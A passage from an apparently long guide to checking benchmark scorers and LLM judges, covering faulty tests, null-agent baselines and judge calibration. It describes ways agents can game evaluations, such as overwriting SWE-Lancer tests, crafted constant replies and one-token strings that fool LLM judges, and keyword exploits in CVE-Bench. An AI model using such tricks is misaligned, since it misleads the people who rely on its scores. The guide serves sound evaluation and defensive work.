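Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, arguing that the collapse came from the design of the experiment. Claude Opus wrote most of the reply, and Kellogg (2025), in *Claude’s rebuttal to Apple’s recent paper went viral*, quotes Lawsen as saying that he intended it as satire. The reply also contained a calculation error, which Lawsen corrected. None of this affects its main objections, which anyone can check.

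The most damaging one concerns River Crossing. With a boat for three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, but Shojaee and colleagues tested such sizes and scored every attempt as a failure. A short program could have shown that these puzzles were unsolvable. With six pairs, each of the 12 people and the boat is on one bank or the other, so there are at most 2^13, or 8,192, arrangements to search. In a revised version of the paper, they kept only the River Crossing puzzles with fewer than six pairs.

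Lawsen's objection about length is right for the largest towers. At his estimate of ten tokens per move, the solution for 12 disks takes 40,950 tokens and the solution for 13 takes 81,910, which is over the limit. The revised paper drops everything above 12 disks. Even 12 disks may not fit, because the prompt asked for the complete list of moves in both the working and the answer, which would take 81,900 tokens.

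But the collapse begins well before the models reach the token limit, as Lawsen accepts. The solution for eight disks needs only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen suggests that the models deliberately cut their lists short, citing a reply posted online in which a model broke off its list "to avoid making this too long". Shojaee and colleagues answer that the first wrong move usually comes early, at around move 40 or 50 of 255 with eight disks and around move 100 of 1,023 with ten. If a model had only cut its list short, the moves it did list would be correct.

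Other experiments support the same conclusion. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, which removes the problem of length. The model still failed consistently at about eight disks and above, with ten trials at each size. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) gave models 30,000 tokens for the same puzzle and found that they never ran out.

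Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and reports very high accuracy in a small number of trials. This is consistent with the Apple results, because Shojaee and colleagues had put the solution algorithm in the prompt and the models still failed at about the same puzzle size. The models probably knew how to solve the puzzle but couldn't carry out hundreds of steps without a mistake. *LEAD* (2026) studies this kind of failure using Tower of Hanoi, with the optimal strategy in the prompt.

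Under this scoring rule, a single wrong move fails the whole attempt. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, independently of the others, it will complete all 255 moves for eight disks in 7.7% of attempts and all 1,023 moves for ten disks in about 0.003%. A model that gets nearly every move right can therefore score zero on ten disks.

The smaller River Crossing puzzles have solutions, so the failures on them are real, but not all models share them. Most of the models that Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested failed from three pairs upwards, although three pairs can cross in 11 moves. They made their first mistake at about move four. Gemini 2.5 Pro had little difficulty with a two-person boat, which the team had used for three pairs, and it solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a four-person boat. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a three-person boat.

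| Reported zero | Does it survive? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi, 13 disks or more | No | The list of moves doesn't fit the output limit |
| Tower of Hanoi, 12 disks | Doubtful | The list fits once but not twice |
| Tower of Hanoi, about 9 to 11 disks | Yes, as a failure to carry out a long procedure | The list fits, and the first mistake comes early |
| River Crossing, six or more pairs, boat for three | No | The puzzle has no solution |
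| River Crossing, three to five pairs | Yes, for the models that failed | The puzzle has a short solution |

A smaller question is how many attempts each accuracy is based on. Shojaee and colleagues left out replies that didn't follow the requested format. With 25 attempts, every accuracy would be a multiple of 4%, but they report 18.2% for DeepSeek-R1 on eight disks, so that figure evidently isn't based on 25 attempts.

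### Tests that reject working code

For programming tasks, replaying a single reference solution can miss the most common fault, which is tests that reject other correct solutions. SWE-bench, for example, gives the model a real bug report from an open-source Python project and the code as it stood before the repair. The model's changes must pass hidden tests, some of which came with the original developer's repair, while the others check that existing features still work. The original repair passes them all, but a different repair that works equally well may fail.

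SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 of these tasks that software engineers had already screened for such problems. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, or 82 tasks:

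| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The tests demand a particular implementation | 35.5% | 49 |
| The tests check for features that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |

In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The description doesn't mention that name, so a model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails. Another task comes from a repair that fixed three bugs. Its description covers only one of them, but its tests cover all three.

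The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the full benchmark. That is a minimum, because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362 tasks, but o3 solved those reliably, so they are less likely to reject correct code. The Decoder, a news site, reported the 59.4% as a share of all the benchmark's tasks, which makes the problem look more than three times as large as the audit showed.

After recommending that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI also audited that benchmark's 731 public tasks in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the 731), and human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

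Some of these faults can raise the score, because the tests are too weak and let incomplete repairs pass. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the 731 tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. The best models passed 80.3% of the tasks, so even by the lower count of broken tasks, at least 7.7% of the benchmark's tasks were broken but passed anyway. Passing a task also doesn't show that its tests are fair. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the description didn't. OpenAI thinks the model had learned such details in training.

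A better check is to collect several solutions from people or models given only the task description, run the tests on all of them, and have an engineer read the ones that fail. If a failed solution meets the description, the tests are wrong.

### Finding faulty items from many models' results

Reviewing every item by hand takes too much work for a benchmark with thousands of questions. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu et al., 2025) uses the results of many models to choose which items a person should review first. An item is suspect if strong models tend to fail it and weak models pass it. The same comparison, applied to a whole benchmark, exposed the problem with DROP.

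The method starts from the common practice of summing up a model by its average score. Truong and colleagues show that if this average captures everything the test says about a model's ability, the results must follow the Rasch model, a standard formula from educational testing:

P(model i answers item j correctly) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − zⱼ))

Here θᵢ is the model's ability and zⱼ is the item's difficulty. The probability of a correct answer rises with ability on every item. A model that gets one item right is therefore more likely to have high ability, and so more likely to get any other item right. This means no two items should be negatively correlated across models. Items that correlate negatively or only weakly with the rest are the first to review.

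Truong and colleagues applied this to nine benchmarks and had experts review the 50 most suspicious items in each. Up to 84% of a benchmark's 50 items had real faults. One faulty item, from the school mathematics test GSM8K, asked for the total price of some popsicles and ice cream bars. The scorer accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00", although the question gave prices to two decimal places. Another, from a safety benchmark, asked in Australian slang for a story about a "bird" who runs a technology company. Models that wrote about actual birds scored higher than models that understood the word to mean a woman.

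Truong and colleagues recommend using the method with results from 60 to 80 models made by at least ten organisations, which an evaluator with a new or private test won't have. The method also flags some sound items, since an item that tests a different skill from the rest can correlate negatively with them. It can't flag an item that every model fails, because an item with the same result for every model has no correlation with the other items. The evaluator still needs a reference answer for those items.

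## Check that empty, constant and wrong answers fail

A scorer that accepts everything would pass every reference answer, so the evaluator also has to give it replies that deserve no credit. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run a null agent that returns an empty reply to every item. In a task with tools, it should stop at once without using any.
2. Run a null agent for each constant answer that might earn credit, such as each letter of a multiple-choice test, "yes", "no", "0", "N/A" and a polite refusal.
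3. Run a program that picks a valid answer at random. Repeat this many times and record the average and the spread.
4. Give the scorer a set of deliberately wrong solutions, each with a known fault.

The evaluator runs the empty, constant and wrong answers through the same extraction and scoring code as the model's replies and records a score for each. The highest of these scores is the floor, and a model has to score clearly above it before its result is evidence of ability.

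Some replies are worth adding because they expose particular faults:

| Reply | Fault it can expose |
|---|---|
| An empty string or a single space | The scorer treats a missing answer as correct |
| An error message from the model's host | The extractor finds an answer in the message |
| The prompt, copied back | The extractor takes an answer from the list of options |
| Every option in one reply | The scorer only checks that the correct answer appears somewhere |
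| "The answer is not B", where B is correct | The scorer ignores the "not" |
| The reference answer to a different item | The scorer accepts anything in the right format |

A constant answer can score higher than random guessing. If B is correct on 32 of 100 four-option items, a program that always replies "B" scores 32%, so the baseline to beat is 32% rather than the 25% expected from random guessing. A model that scores 34% on this test may just be choosing B most of the time.

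For tests where guessing sets the floor, there is a simple correction. Suppose a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest with a success rate of c. Then

score = k + (1 − k)c, so k = (score − c) / (1 − c)

With four options and a score of 70%, k is 0.45/0.75, or 60%. The correction assumes the model does no worse than the guesser on items it doesn't know.

Constant answers can also pass safety tests. A program that refuses every request gets a perfect score on a test with only harmful requests, so the test also needs harmless requests, where refusing counts as a failure. Some constant replies also get high scores from LLM judges, so the judges need to be tested separately.

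### The agent that did nothing on τ-bench

τ-bench tests AI agents, which are models that use tools over many steps, on customer service. The agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up records in a database and changes bookings or orders. Some customers ask for things that the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should then leave the database as it is, and the scorer counts an unchanged database as a success.

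Some requests in τ-bench are impossible, and the correct response to them leaves the database unchanged. An agent that returns only empty replies also leaves it unchanged, so it passes these tasks. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that they make up 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. The empty agent scored 38% on the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o scored 35%.

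The GPT-4o agent's lower score doesn't mean it was worse at the job than an agent that does nothing, because the overall score combines possible and impossible tasks. If 38 of 100 airline tasks are impossible, an agent that scores 35% could have completed 56% of the 62 possible tasks and failed every impossible one, or it could have passed 35 impossible tasks and never completed a possible request. The correction for guessing doesn't help, as it gives a negative result here because a real agent can fail a task that the empty agent passes, for example by making the forbidden change. It is better to report the possible and impossible tasks separately.

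An impossible request should leave the database unchanged, so the scorer can't fail every agent that changes nothing. It can also check for actions that only a competent agent would take, such as looking up the ticket and telling the customer that the change isn't allowed. Another option is to pair each forbidden request with an allowed one that differs in a single detail, and to give credit only when the agent handles both correctly, so that an agent that never acts fails every pair.

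Zhu and colleagues sort such problems by two conditions that a sound agent benchmark has to meet. Task validity means an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the task is supposed to measure. Outcome validity means a positive result from the scorer shows the agent did the task. They assessed ten popular agent benchmarks and found seven with flaws in task validity and seven in outcome validity.

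The τ-bench problem fits under either heading, and the paper uses both. Its introduction calls the problem a failure of task validity, because an agent can succeed without knowing anything about airline rules. Its list of findings calls it a failure of outcome validity, because the scorer compares the database with an end state that is too easy to reach. The choice matters mainly because it suggests whether to change the tasks or the scorer.

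τ-bench also rewarded an agent that does far too much. In 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the retail tasks, the correct answer is a piece of text from the database, and the scorer looks for it anywhere in the reply. An agent that prints the whole database passes all of these tasks. Combined with the impossible requests, this raises the score available without ability to 40% on the airline tasks. A metric that penalises extra words, such as the F1 used for DROP, would not have this problem.

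WebArena, which tests agents on websites, has a smaller version of the same fault. For some tasks the correct answer is "N/A", and the LLM judge accepts an empty reply as equivalent. An agent that does nothing passes 4.4% of the tasks. An error of that size could decide a comparison between two agents whose scores are a few points apart.

Zhu and colleagues warn that these figures apply to the benchmark versions they tested and that later revisions may give different results. An evaluator should run the empty agent on the version in use, particularly since the developers of τ-bench, WebArena and SWE-bench Verified had not reported a score for one.

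### Credit for mentioning a tool

Empty replies can't expose a keyword scorer, because they contain no keywords. *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (Santillana, 2026) describes two small Spanish-language cybersecurity models, with 662 million and 1.1 billion parameters, which scored 0.660 and 0.650 on a test of tool use. In practice, the smaller model wrote usable tool calls, while the larger one wrote disconnected prose and had never been seen to call a tool.

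These models call a tool by writing a special marker followed by structured text with the tool's name and arguments, so that another program can run the tool. The scorer didn't check for this structure. According to Santillana, who inspected the scoring code, it could give credit whenever the expected tool's name appeared anywhere in the reply. A model that only wrote about `bash_exec`, a tool for running commands, could therefore get the same credit as a model that called it.

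Santillana then ran a strict check under conditions that favoured the models. The check used examples from their training data, including the instructions that listed the available tools, and ran them through the same code as in training. At each step the model produced its most probable token. A reply passed only if it contained a complete, correctly formed tool call. The smaller model passed on all six examples, while the larger one passed on none in repeated runs of four to six examples.

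A larger run of the check used 269 examples and a different checkpoint, or saved state, of the larger model. The smaller model passed 92.6% of the examples and the larger model passed 10.0%, or about 27. But the larger model produced a readable call on only five. Its other passes probably came from examples where the correct reply contains no call. If so, a model that never produced a readable call would still score above zero, even on the strict check.

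Another experiment shows this kind of floor more clearly. It used 238 new prompts, of which 166 required a tool call and 72 required an ordinary answer. The larger model started a call on only one prompt, yet it passed about 56% of those that required an ordinary answer. It would have passed all 72 if the scorer hadn't also rejected degenerate answers. The smaller model started a call on all 166 prompts that required one, but also on most of the others. It answered without a call on 35% of the general security questions, and on only 9% of conceptual questions that mentioned something like a command or a known vulnerability.

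If every prompt required a tool call, the test would hide the smaller model's bias, and if none did, it would hide the larger model's. The evaluator can anticipate both problems by running two null agents, one that always calls a tool and one that never does. An agent that writes fluent text but never calls a tool would pass up to 30% of these 238 prompts.

Santillana's own scorer for the new prompts was also faulty. It was supposed to check that the model had copied the right detail from the prompt into the call, such as an IP address, but it accepted any value that wasn't empty. After Santillana fixed it, the smaller model's pass rate on the four affected tools fell from 72.6% to 47.4%. The larger model, which had by then been retrained to call tools, fell from 65.2% to 54.1%, which put it ahead of the smaller one. Running the scorer on a call with the right tool and the wrong IP address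 would have exposed the fault before the experiment.

The study has several weaknesses, most of which Santillana points out. The original benchmark scores come from single runs, and the first strict check used at most six examples. The benchmark ran on a converted copy of each model, while the strict check ran on the original, and earlier conversions in the same project had introduced errors. In another record, the larger model never scores above 0.085 on the same metric, and Santillana hasn't explained the large gap between that and 0.650. The two models also differ in size and training, so comparing them can't show why only one learned to call tools. That last weakness doesn't affect the case against the scorer, because a scorer that accepts a tool's name in ordinary prose isn't measuring tool use in any model.

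Zhu and colleagues found a similar fault in CVE-Bench, a test of whether agents can attack web applications. One type of attack tells a database to pause if a guess about its contents is right, then measures the delay. The scorer searched the database log for the pause command, `SLEEP`, without checking whether the database had carried it out, so an agent could pass by putting the word anywhere in a query. This inflated measured performance by 32.5%. Another attack is supposed to make the web application contact a forbidden server. The scorer only checked whether something had contacted the server, so an agent could pass by contacting it directly. Blocking direct contact lowered agents' success rates by 10%.

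In each of these cases, a useful wrong solution contains the sign the scorer looks for but doesn't do the task. For a tool-use test, it could be the sentence "I would use `bash_exec` here". For the database attack, it could be a failed query that contains `SLEEP`.

### Count how many wrong solutions the tests catch

For programming tasks, the evaluator can measure how well the tests find faults by writing a set of broken programs, running every test on every program, and recording which tests each program fails. Software engineers automate a version of this with mutation testing, in which a tool makes small changes to working code and checks whether any tests fail.

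Take a function that merges intervals if they overlap or touch. Given (1, 2) and (2, 3), it should return (1, 3). Given (1, 2) and (3, 4), it should leave them separate. This table shows how five broken programs would do on three tests:

| Broken program | Merges (1, 2) and (2, 3) | Keeps (1, 2) and (3, 4) separate | Leaves the caller's unsorted list as it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always returns an empty list | Fails | Fails | Passes |
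| Returns the input unchanged | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Always returns (1, 3) | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Also merges intervals with a gap of one | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Sorts the caller's own list | Passes | Passes | Fails |

With only the first test, three of the five broken programs would pass. The second test catches two of those, and only the third test catches the remaining one.

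The last two faults come from Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*. Gozel, who is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators, used four small Python tasks to study whether a program that searches for high-scoring code would end up with incorrect code. Some tests were visible to the search, and a hidden set measured whether the code was correct. The visible tests for the interval task included (1, 2) and (2, 3), but no case with a gap of one between intervals. In two runs of 96 programs each, 90 and 93 got high scores, passed every visible test and failed the hidden ones.

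Before relying on the hidden tests, Gozel wrote sixteen broken implementations. Some returned answers computed in advance, some suppressed errors, and others made mistakes at the boundaries of the allowed input. The hidden tests caught fifteen of them. Gozel also found that, for one task, only the visible tests checked error handling, so Gozel added a hidden test for it and ran the broken implementations again.

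The implementation that passed the tests sorts the caller's list, which changes data that belongs to another part of the program. One hidden test was meant to catch this, but its list was already in order, so sorting it changed nothing. However, the task description doesn't include a requirement to leave the list unchanged, so a program that sorts it arguably isn't wrong. The evaluator should either add that requirement and give the test an unsorted list, or remove both the test and the broken program.

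Fifteen out of sixteen is a detection rate of 94%, with a 95% confidence interval from 70% to almost 100%. That range assumes that the sixteen faults are a random sample of the faults that matter, but they aren't, because one person chose them. The evaluator can make the set more realistic by adding wrong solutions that models have produced. Reporting which kinds of fault the suite missed also helps, since a suite that misses one boundary mistake will probably miss others like it.

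The same grid shows which tests don't help tell broken programs from correct ones. Gozel calls a hidden test reachable if at least one known broken program fails it after passing all the visible tests. Twelve of the thirteen hidden tests were reachable. Every program, correct or broken, passed the other one, the test with the sorted list. When the score is the share of tests passed, such a test also raises the scores of broken programs. The interval task had three hidden tests, so a program that failed one of them scored 0.667. Without the test that every program passed, it would have scored 0.5.

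Whether a test catches a fault often depends on its inputs. KernelBench, which tests whether models can write fast code for graphics processors, compares each program's output with that of a correct version on random inputs. Some of these programs compute ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. If all the random inputs happened to be negative, a program that always returned zero would pass. KernelBench also varied only the numbers in its inputs, not their shape or memory layout. Zhu and colleagues re-examined a set of generated programs and found that this limited variation had inflated the share judged correct by 31 percentage points.

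Agents that can run code may also interfere with the scorer, so the set of wrong solutions should include some that attempt this. SWE-Lancer, a test based on freelance programming jobs, kept its test files in a password-protected archive, which stopped the agent from reading them but not from overwriting them. An agent could replace every test with one that only checks whether 1 equals 1, and score 100% without doing any of the work. A 2026 audit of popular agent benchmarks by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, which Gozel cites, found many flaws of a few recurring kinds and produced working exploits for them.

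Weak tests can change which model ranks first. Zhu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which agents passed 5.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified without producing a correct repair. As a result, 24% of the top 50 positions on the benchmark's leaderboard were wrong.

### Reference-solution and do-nothing runs in agent frameworks

Some agent frameworks make it easy to run the reference solution in place of a model. Terminal-Bench tests agents on tasks in a command-line terminal, and each task has its own software environment, a solution that a person has verified, and a set of tests. Version 2.0 has 89 tasks, and according to Inspect Evals' *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, the developers used human reviewers and LLMs to confirm that the tasks can be solved.

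The same team built Harbor, a framework for running such tasks. Harbor's *Task Structure* describes a built-in "Oracle" agent that copies the task's solution into the environment and runs it. The task's test script then checks the result and writes a score to a file, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure. The solution is optional, but without it developers can't use the Oracle agent to check the task. Meridian Labs' *Agents and Solvers* describes an equivalent for Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation framework.

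The opposite check runs an agent that does nothing. Abundant AI's *Task Criteria*, a guide to reviewing tasks that covers the Terminal-Bench basics, requires both. It calls the do-nothing run a "NOP check", short for "no operation", and explains that the tests should fail when there is no solution. The two results have to be read together:

| Reference solution | Do-nothing agent | What it suggests |
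|---|---|---|
| Passes | Fails | The tests can tell these two cases apart |
| Passes | Passes | The tests accept the starting state, or doing nothing is the right response |
| Fails | Fails | The solution, the environment or the tests are broken |
| Fails | Passes | The tests may reward an unchanged environment or have success and failure reversed |

Tests should pass the reference solution and fail an agent that does nothing, but tests that do both can still accept wrong answers. Suppose a task asks the agent to write a report to a file, and the tests only check that the file exists. An agent that creates an empty file would pass. To catch this, the evaluator can also run an agent that creates every expected file but puts nothing useful in it.

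Both runs are easy to repeat once set up, so the evaluator can rerun them whenever the environment changes. For example, OSWorld, which tests agents on ordinary computer programs, had a scorer that depended on the layout of real websites. After some of those sites changed, 13 of the 46 Chrome browser tasks no longer worked. Zhu and colleagues found that this lowered a leading open-source agent's score on the Chrome tasks by 28 percentage points.

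## Test an LLM judge on answers of known quality

Some replies, such as essays or long customer-service conversations, have no fixed answer for a program to check them against. Evaluators often give these to an LLM judge, a second model that reads the reply and scoring instructions and returns a verdict. The judge has its own prompt, chat template and token limit, and code must extract its verdict, so it can fail in the same ways as the model under test.

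When scoring code rejects a reference answer, the evaluator can find the fault and fix it. An LLM judge makes some mistakes even when nothing is broken, so the evaluator has to measure how often it makes each kind. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the extreme case of a judge that marks every reply as correct. This judge accepts all correct answers, which gives it a sensitivity of 100%, but it also reports 100% accuracy for every model, and the evaluator can detect the problem only by testing it on wrong answers.

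### Build the labelled set

1. Decide which verdict counts as positive. For a judge of correctness it is "correct", and for a judge that looks for sabotage it is a flag.
2. Collect replies for each of the groups in the table below, with labels that don't come from the judge.
3. Run the judge on them with the same prompt, model version, settings and verdict extraction as for the real replies.
4. Calculate the sensitivity s from the replies that deserve a positive verdict and the false-positive rate f from those that don't. Count unreadable verdicts separately.

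| Group | For a judge of correctness | For a judge that flags sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Clear passes | Correct answers in several wordings, which it should accept | Tasks done honestly, which it should not flag |
| Clear failures | Plausible wrong answers, which it should reject | Tasks with a planted act of sabotage, which it should flag |
| Empty text | A blank reply, which it should reject | A blank transcript, which it should report as impossible to judge |
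| Fluent irrelevant text | A good answer to another question, which it should reject | An honest transcript of another task, which it should not flag |

It is best to report f for each group as well as overall. Suppose a judge of correctness accepts 10 of 50 plausible wrong answers and none of 50 blank replies. The overall false-positive rate is 10%, but it is 20% for plausible wrong answers, which will make up most of a working model's mistakes.

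The set also needs to be fairly large. If a judge detects 80 of 100 true cases and wrongly flags 5 of 100 non-cases, the 95% confidence intervals are 71% to 87% for the detection rate s and about 2% to 11% for the false-positive rate f.

### Replies without content that judges accept

A constant reply can beat real models if someone designs it for the judge. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested this on AlpacaEval 2.0 with null agents that gave the same reply to every instruction. For each of the benchmark's 805 instructions, a GPT-4 judge chose between the tested model's reply and a reference reply, also from GPT-4. The main score was a win rate adjusted for the judge's preference for long replies.

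The first attempt used replies that ChatGPT had written to sound persuasive, which won less than 1% of the comparisons. The next used a reply that imitated the layout of the judge's prompt, so the judge misread part of the reply as the material to compare. It reached an adjusted win rate of 76.8%. Adding a string of text found by automated search raised the rate to 86.5%, while the best verified score for a real model was 57.5%. The same method scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench, where the best verified scores for real models were 82.6 and 8.96.

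The judge was a GPT-4 version from 2023, so a current judge might fail at a different rate. The gap between the two kinds of constant reply is still useful to know, because an evaluator who had tested this judge only with ordinary constant replies would have measured a false-positive rate near zero and missed the weakness.

Later work found judges that accept much simpler strings. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested single punctuation marks and phrases that open an argument without continuing it, such as "Thought process:". According to a survey, *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), the highest false-positive rates for such strings were 80–90%, and the affected judges included GPT-4o, Claude 4 and open models with about 70 billion parameters. Adding a one-character string to a labelled set takes almost no work.

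*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) uses families of such strings to audit judges before they supply the reward in a model's training. These include symbols alone, an opening phrase with nothing after it, and a short phrase, such as "Final Decision: Yes", repeated several times. Even a modest acceptance rate can matter in training. If the judge accepts a string 10% of the time and the model produces it in 4% of its replies, then under the experiment's settings the model is rewarded for it about once per training step, or about 300 times over the whole run. In a one-off evaluation, the same rates would add only 0.4 percentage points to the score.

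### Damage a good answer in a known way

One way to get cases of known quality is to start with a good answer and make it worse. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, used this method to test a judge of reasoning traces, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. The judge scores each trace from 0 to 4 on legibility (whether a person can follow the text) and on coverage (whether the text contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer).

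Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind began with one good trace for a chemistry problem. To lower its legibility, they replaced the explanations with increasingly flowery or nonsensical language, ending with random characters. To lower its coverage, they removed more and more of the derivation until only a stated intention to solve the problem remained. They wrote down the score or narrow range that each version should get, then revised the judge's prompt until the scores matched. The match is weak evidence that the judge is accurate, because they fitted the prompt to these cases.

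They then tested the judge on other traces, all from difficult questions that a model had answered correctly. They used programs and a language model to damage the traces by encoding the text, switching languages every few words, removing the most important step, or replacing the whole trace with an empty string. The exact score each version deserved was unknown, but the direction of change was clear. The original traces scored near 100% on both legibility and coverage. Damage to legibility cut the legibility score to between 0 and 50%, while removing steps lowered coverage and often left legibility high. A judge that rated only general quality would probably have lowered both scores together.

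These tests matter because the five models in the study scored between 95% and 100% on both measures, and a judge that gave every trace full marks would have produced nearly the same results. The tests with damaged traces rule out that explanation, but they can't show that the judge would detect every kind of bad reasoning that occurs naturally. Emmons and colleagues also warn that their measures may overestimate how easy a model is to monitor in practice.

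### Damage an agent and leave its transcripts alone

In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) impaired the agent that produced the text. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, in 12 configurations with the same instructions and tools. Eight had workable settings. The other four severely limited the length of each output, the number of steps or the number of errors allowed, so the agent usually couldn't finish. Programs checked whether it had completed the customer's task, mostly by inspecting the database.

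One LLM judge read the full transcript, including the tool calls, and rated the quality of service. Another saw only the conversation and rated it as a customer would. Three people also rated a sample of conversations without seeing the outcome. The scores below, averaged over configurations, run from 1 to 7:

| Configuration | Tasks completed | Judge with full transcript | Judge with conversation only | People |
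|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight workable ones | 65% | 4.2 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| Four damaged ones | 5% | 2.3 | 4.1 | 3.3 |
| Damaged, limit of six steps | 0% | 2.7 | 4.9 | 4.6 |

The judge that saw the full transcript scored all four damaged configurations below all eight working ones. The judge that saw only the conversation scored the agent limited to six steps as high as any working configuration. That agent was polite and seemed helpful in each turn, but it ran out of steps before it could make the change the customer wanted.

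Comparing the judges with people would not have revealed this problem. On a sample of 150 conversations, the LLM judges' ratings closely followed the human ones. But 57.5% of the conversations that people rated as satisfactory had failed, about the same as the 57.3% failure rate for the whole sample, so a good rating did not help predict success. The labels for a control set therefore have to record what the evaluation is meant to measure. For a test of task success, they should come from the state of the database, not from an impression of the conversation.

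Damaging agents with tight limits also tests a judge on only one kind of failure. In a larger experiment with 25 agents, 96.5% of the failed conversations ended normally but with the wrong result. A program that checked only whether the conversation had finished could pick out the damaged configurations but would have missed nearly all these failures. A judge that can tell a broken agent from a working one may also still be poor at comparing two good ones. Among pairs of agents whose success rates differed by less than 10 percentage points, the judge with the full transcript preferred the less successful agent 31% of the time, compared with 0.9% for pairs further apart.

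### Hide weak answers among real ones

Known cases can also go into the main run, where they are judged under the same settings as everything else. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *What Proves You Wrong*, did this in Lit2Test, a benchmark in which models read four related papers and propose an experiment, and a judge compares the proposals in pairs. Among the real pairs, they hid eight that each compared a real proposal with one that a simple program had assembled from keywords and a template. The judge chose the real proposal in all eight, and human raters did so in 11 of 12 judgements.

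Eight pairs are enough to catch a judge that chooses at random, which would get all of them right only once in 256 tries. They are too few to tell how often a judge that is usually right makes mistakes, because one that failed 31% of such comparisons would still have a 5% chance of passing all eight.

More informative tests used 20 real proposals with one part of each damaged, such as the metric that would decide the experiment or the result that would refute the hypothesis. When the defect was obvious, the judge preferred the clean version in all 40 comparisons for each part, and the score for the damaged part fell by about 2 points out of 4. Subtler defects lowered the score by 0.6 to 0.8 points.

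A judge that simply preferred the original wording could have appeared to detect the subtle defects. As a negative control, the researchers made sham edits, which rewrote the same passages in the same style without adding a defect. The judge called every one of these comparisons a tie.

Wang and colleagues also showed the judge every pair of real proposals twice, reversing the order the second time. Of 1,200 pairs, 250 produced a different winner or at least one tie, and they reported these separately. A judge that always chose the first proposal would pick a different winner in the two showings of every pair. In a single pass with the order shuffled, the same judge would give every model a win rate of about 50%, which an evaluator could mistake for a close contest.

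### Read the labelled cases before using them

A labelled set can be faulty too, especially if a model wrote the bad answers. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026) describes a study that tested whether judges could choose a factual answer over a false one in Turkish and English. The model DeepSeek wrote the Turkish answers. One judge, GLM, chose the factual answer 96% of the time in English but only about 64% in Turkish. GLM appeared to be weaker in Turkish because it had seen less of the language in training.

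Ballı checked the result in four ways, and each seemed to support it:

| Check | Result | Apparent meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Replication | The gap appeared with 50 items and again with 500 | It wasn't a chance result |
| A larger sample | With 500 items, the 95% interval for GLM's accuracy in Turkish was 60–68% | The estimate was precise |
| A search for the mechanism | GLM's developers had trained it mostly on Chinese and English, and the false answers were very short | A judge with weaker Turkish would struggle most with so little text |
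| A controlled swap | GLM scored 61% when DeepSeek wrote the answers and 100% when Gemini did | GLM had trouble with DeepSeek's writing in particular |

The false answers were unfinished. Ballı had set a limit of five tokens for the judges, which only had to reply "A" or "B", but the code also applied it to DeepSeek when it wrote the answers. Reading about twenty items revealed the problem. In 81.0% of the items, the false answer was the start of a conversational phrase, such as the Turkish for "of course". In 12.2%, it was identical to the factual answer, and the rest were other fragments.

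With a limit of 300 tokens and a prompt that forbade introductory phrases, 98.8% of the false answers were usable and GLM's accuracy rose to 100%. The swap had been a clue to the cause, because Gemini's answers went through separate code without the limit. The search for a mechanism had turned up another clue, which was that DeepSeek's answers averaged two words and Gemini's about 45. Ballı had explained the difference in length instead of opening the file to see why DeepSeek's answers were so short.

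A larger sample can't reveal a fault that affects every item, and repeating the study with the same code reproduces it. Ballı now recommends reading 15 to 20 items from each source before calculating any statistics. A 99% chance of seeing at least one faulty item requires reading 13 items if 30% are faulty and 44 if 10% are, by the same calculation as in the rule of three. Someone who reads 20 items will miss a fault that affects 5% of the items in a source more than a third of the time. Sorting the items by length and reading the shortest first can help reveal truncated text.

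If software makes the bad answers, it can also check them, which takes less work than reading each one. Ballı had a program change the number in 50 sentences but deliberately made it skip 20 of the sentences. Comparing each sentence with its original found all 20 that hadn't changed. This comparison only shows whether the text changed, and sentences made this way may be less natural than a model's own mistakes. But an evaluator can use them for part of the set and check the rest by reading.

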